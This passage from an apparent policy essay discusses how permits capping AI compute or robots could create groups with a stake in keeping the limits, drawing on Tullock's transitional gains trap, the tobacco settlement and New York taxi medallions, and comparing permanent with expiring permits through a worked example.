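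On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the government had issued new export rules the day before. The 25% share now has almost no sales to apply to. A government that depended on the money would probably have tried harder to keep the sales, so the episode is a weak test of whether revenue leads governments to weaken limits.

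Tobacco is a stronger example, because states that had sued the industry over the harm from smoking gained a financial reason to protect it. In a 1998 settlement, the largest American cigarette companies agreed to make yearly payments to most US states. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris, one of those companies, to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict over its "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss a payment of about $2.6 billion to the states. Attorneys general from more than 30 states then asked the court to reduce the bond.

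The same danger applies to Faivre and Cen's suggestion that a tax on AI could pay for AI oversight. If a regulator's budget rose with the amount of compute in use, the regulator would have to cut its own staff whenever it cut compute. Congress could avoid this by setting the regulator's budget in advance and covering any shortfall from general taxes.

### Tullock's transitional gains trap

Permanent rights create another group that depends on the limit, a problem Tullock described in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975). When a government creates a valuable right, the first owners gain. If they sell it, the price includes the extra profit that buyers expect to make, so later owners earn only a normal return but would lose heavily if the government abolished the right.

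Suppose each of the 50 permits in the worked example is permanent and earns 30 a year. If investors want a return of 10%, a permit sells for 300, and the buyer earns no more than it could by investing elsewhere.

Now suppose better safety methods make it reasonable to loosen the cap to 70 units. Each permit would earn only 10 a year and be worth 100, so the buyer would lose 200. If the state abolished the cap, permit owners would lose 15,000 in total. Customers would gain 1,950 a year, which is worth 19,500 at the same rate of return. They could compensate the owners in full and still be 4,500 better off, but somebody would have to persuade them, or taxpayers, to pay.

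New York's taxis show how large the losses can become. A 1937 law led the city to limit taxi licences, known as medallions, which originally cost $10 each. The number stayed below 14,000 as the city and its economy grew, and by 2014 a medallion sold for more than $1 million. Many owners were drivers who had borrowed most of the price, so they received little of the scarcity rent. Earlier owners had already taken it, and lenders collected interest on the loans.

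Brian Rosenthal reported in the New York Times in 2019 that the city had also made more than $855 million by selling medallions and taxing private sales. He found that reckless lending had helped push up prices, so the $1 million price was partly a bubble and not a reliable measure of the rent.

Tullock's theory predicts that owners will block attempts to issue many more licences, and New York added few taxi medallions. Uber and similar companies entered the market with cars that didn't need them. By 2018 the city had about 80,000 app-based cars, and some medallions sold for less than $200,000. A driver who had borrowed $700,000 could owe $500,000 more than the medallion was worth. Hundreds of owners went bankrupt, and in 2021 the city agreed to help pay down owners' loans and guarantee the rest.

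An AI permit could lose its value in the same way if customers switched to foreign or open-weight models outside the cap. Companies that had borrowed to buy permits would then demand a bailout or a ban on those models.

### Permits that expire

Auctioning permanent permits still puts their owners in Tullock's trap from the first day, because even the original buyers pay full price. The state collects 300 per permit at the start, and every later government faces companies that would lose most of what they paid if it loosened the cap.

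Short-lived permits put much less money at risk. The table shows the most a company would pay for a permit that earns 30 a year, received at the end of each year, if the company requires a 10% return. A company that paid this much would lose all of it if the state abolished the cap the next day.

| Length of permit | Price |
|---|---|
| Permanent | 300 |
| 10 years | 184 |
| 5 years | 114 |
| 1 year | 27 |

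With one-year permits, the state could usually avoid even the last of these losses by waiting until the permits expired. It could then sell 70 the following year instead of 50 without reducing the value of permits that people had already bought.

Expiry also makes it cheaper to tighten the cap, because the state can sell fewer permits the next year. If it had sold 50 permanent permits, buying back 10 could cost up to 400 each, or 4,000 in total, because a permit earns 40 a year when only 40 units are available. The state could instead reduce what every permit allows by a fifth. The owners would probably not object, because each permit would then earn 32 a year instead of 30. They would object to a much deeper cut, such as a cap of 20 units, because each permit would then cover 0.4 of a unit and earn only 24.

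This flexibility is especially useful for AI, because a limit that seems right one year may look far too strict or too loose the next. But companies take a risk when they build a data centre that will outlast their permits. A supporter of strict limits might also prefer permanent rights, because the owners of those rights would resist loosening the cap.

Plan A's permits would create a mild version of the trap, because the price of a permit to build a robot becomes part of that robot's value. Suppose a company pays $200,000 for a permit and the price falls to $50,000 the next year because governments raise the cap. Competitors can then add a robot for $150,000 less, so the company's robot loses up to that much in resale value. Owners of existing robots would have a reason to oppose a higher cap, though a weaker one than taxi owners had, since robots wear out.

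Short-term permits don't protect people who come to rely on the dividend. If a family took out a mortgage counting on $45,000 a year from the government, and a change in the cap then halved the payment, they would be in much the same position as the taxi drivers.
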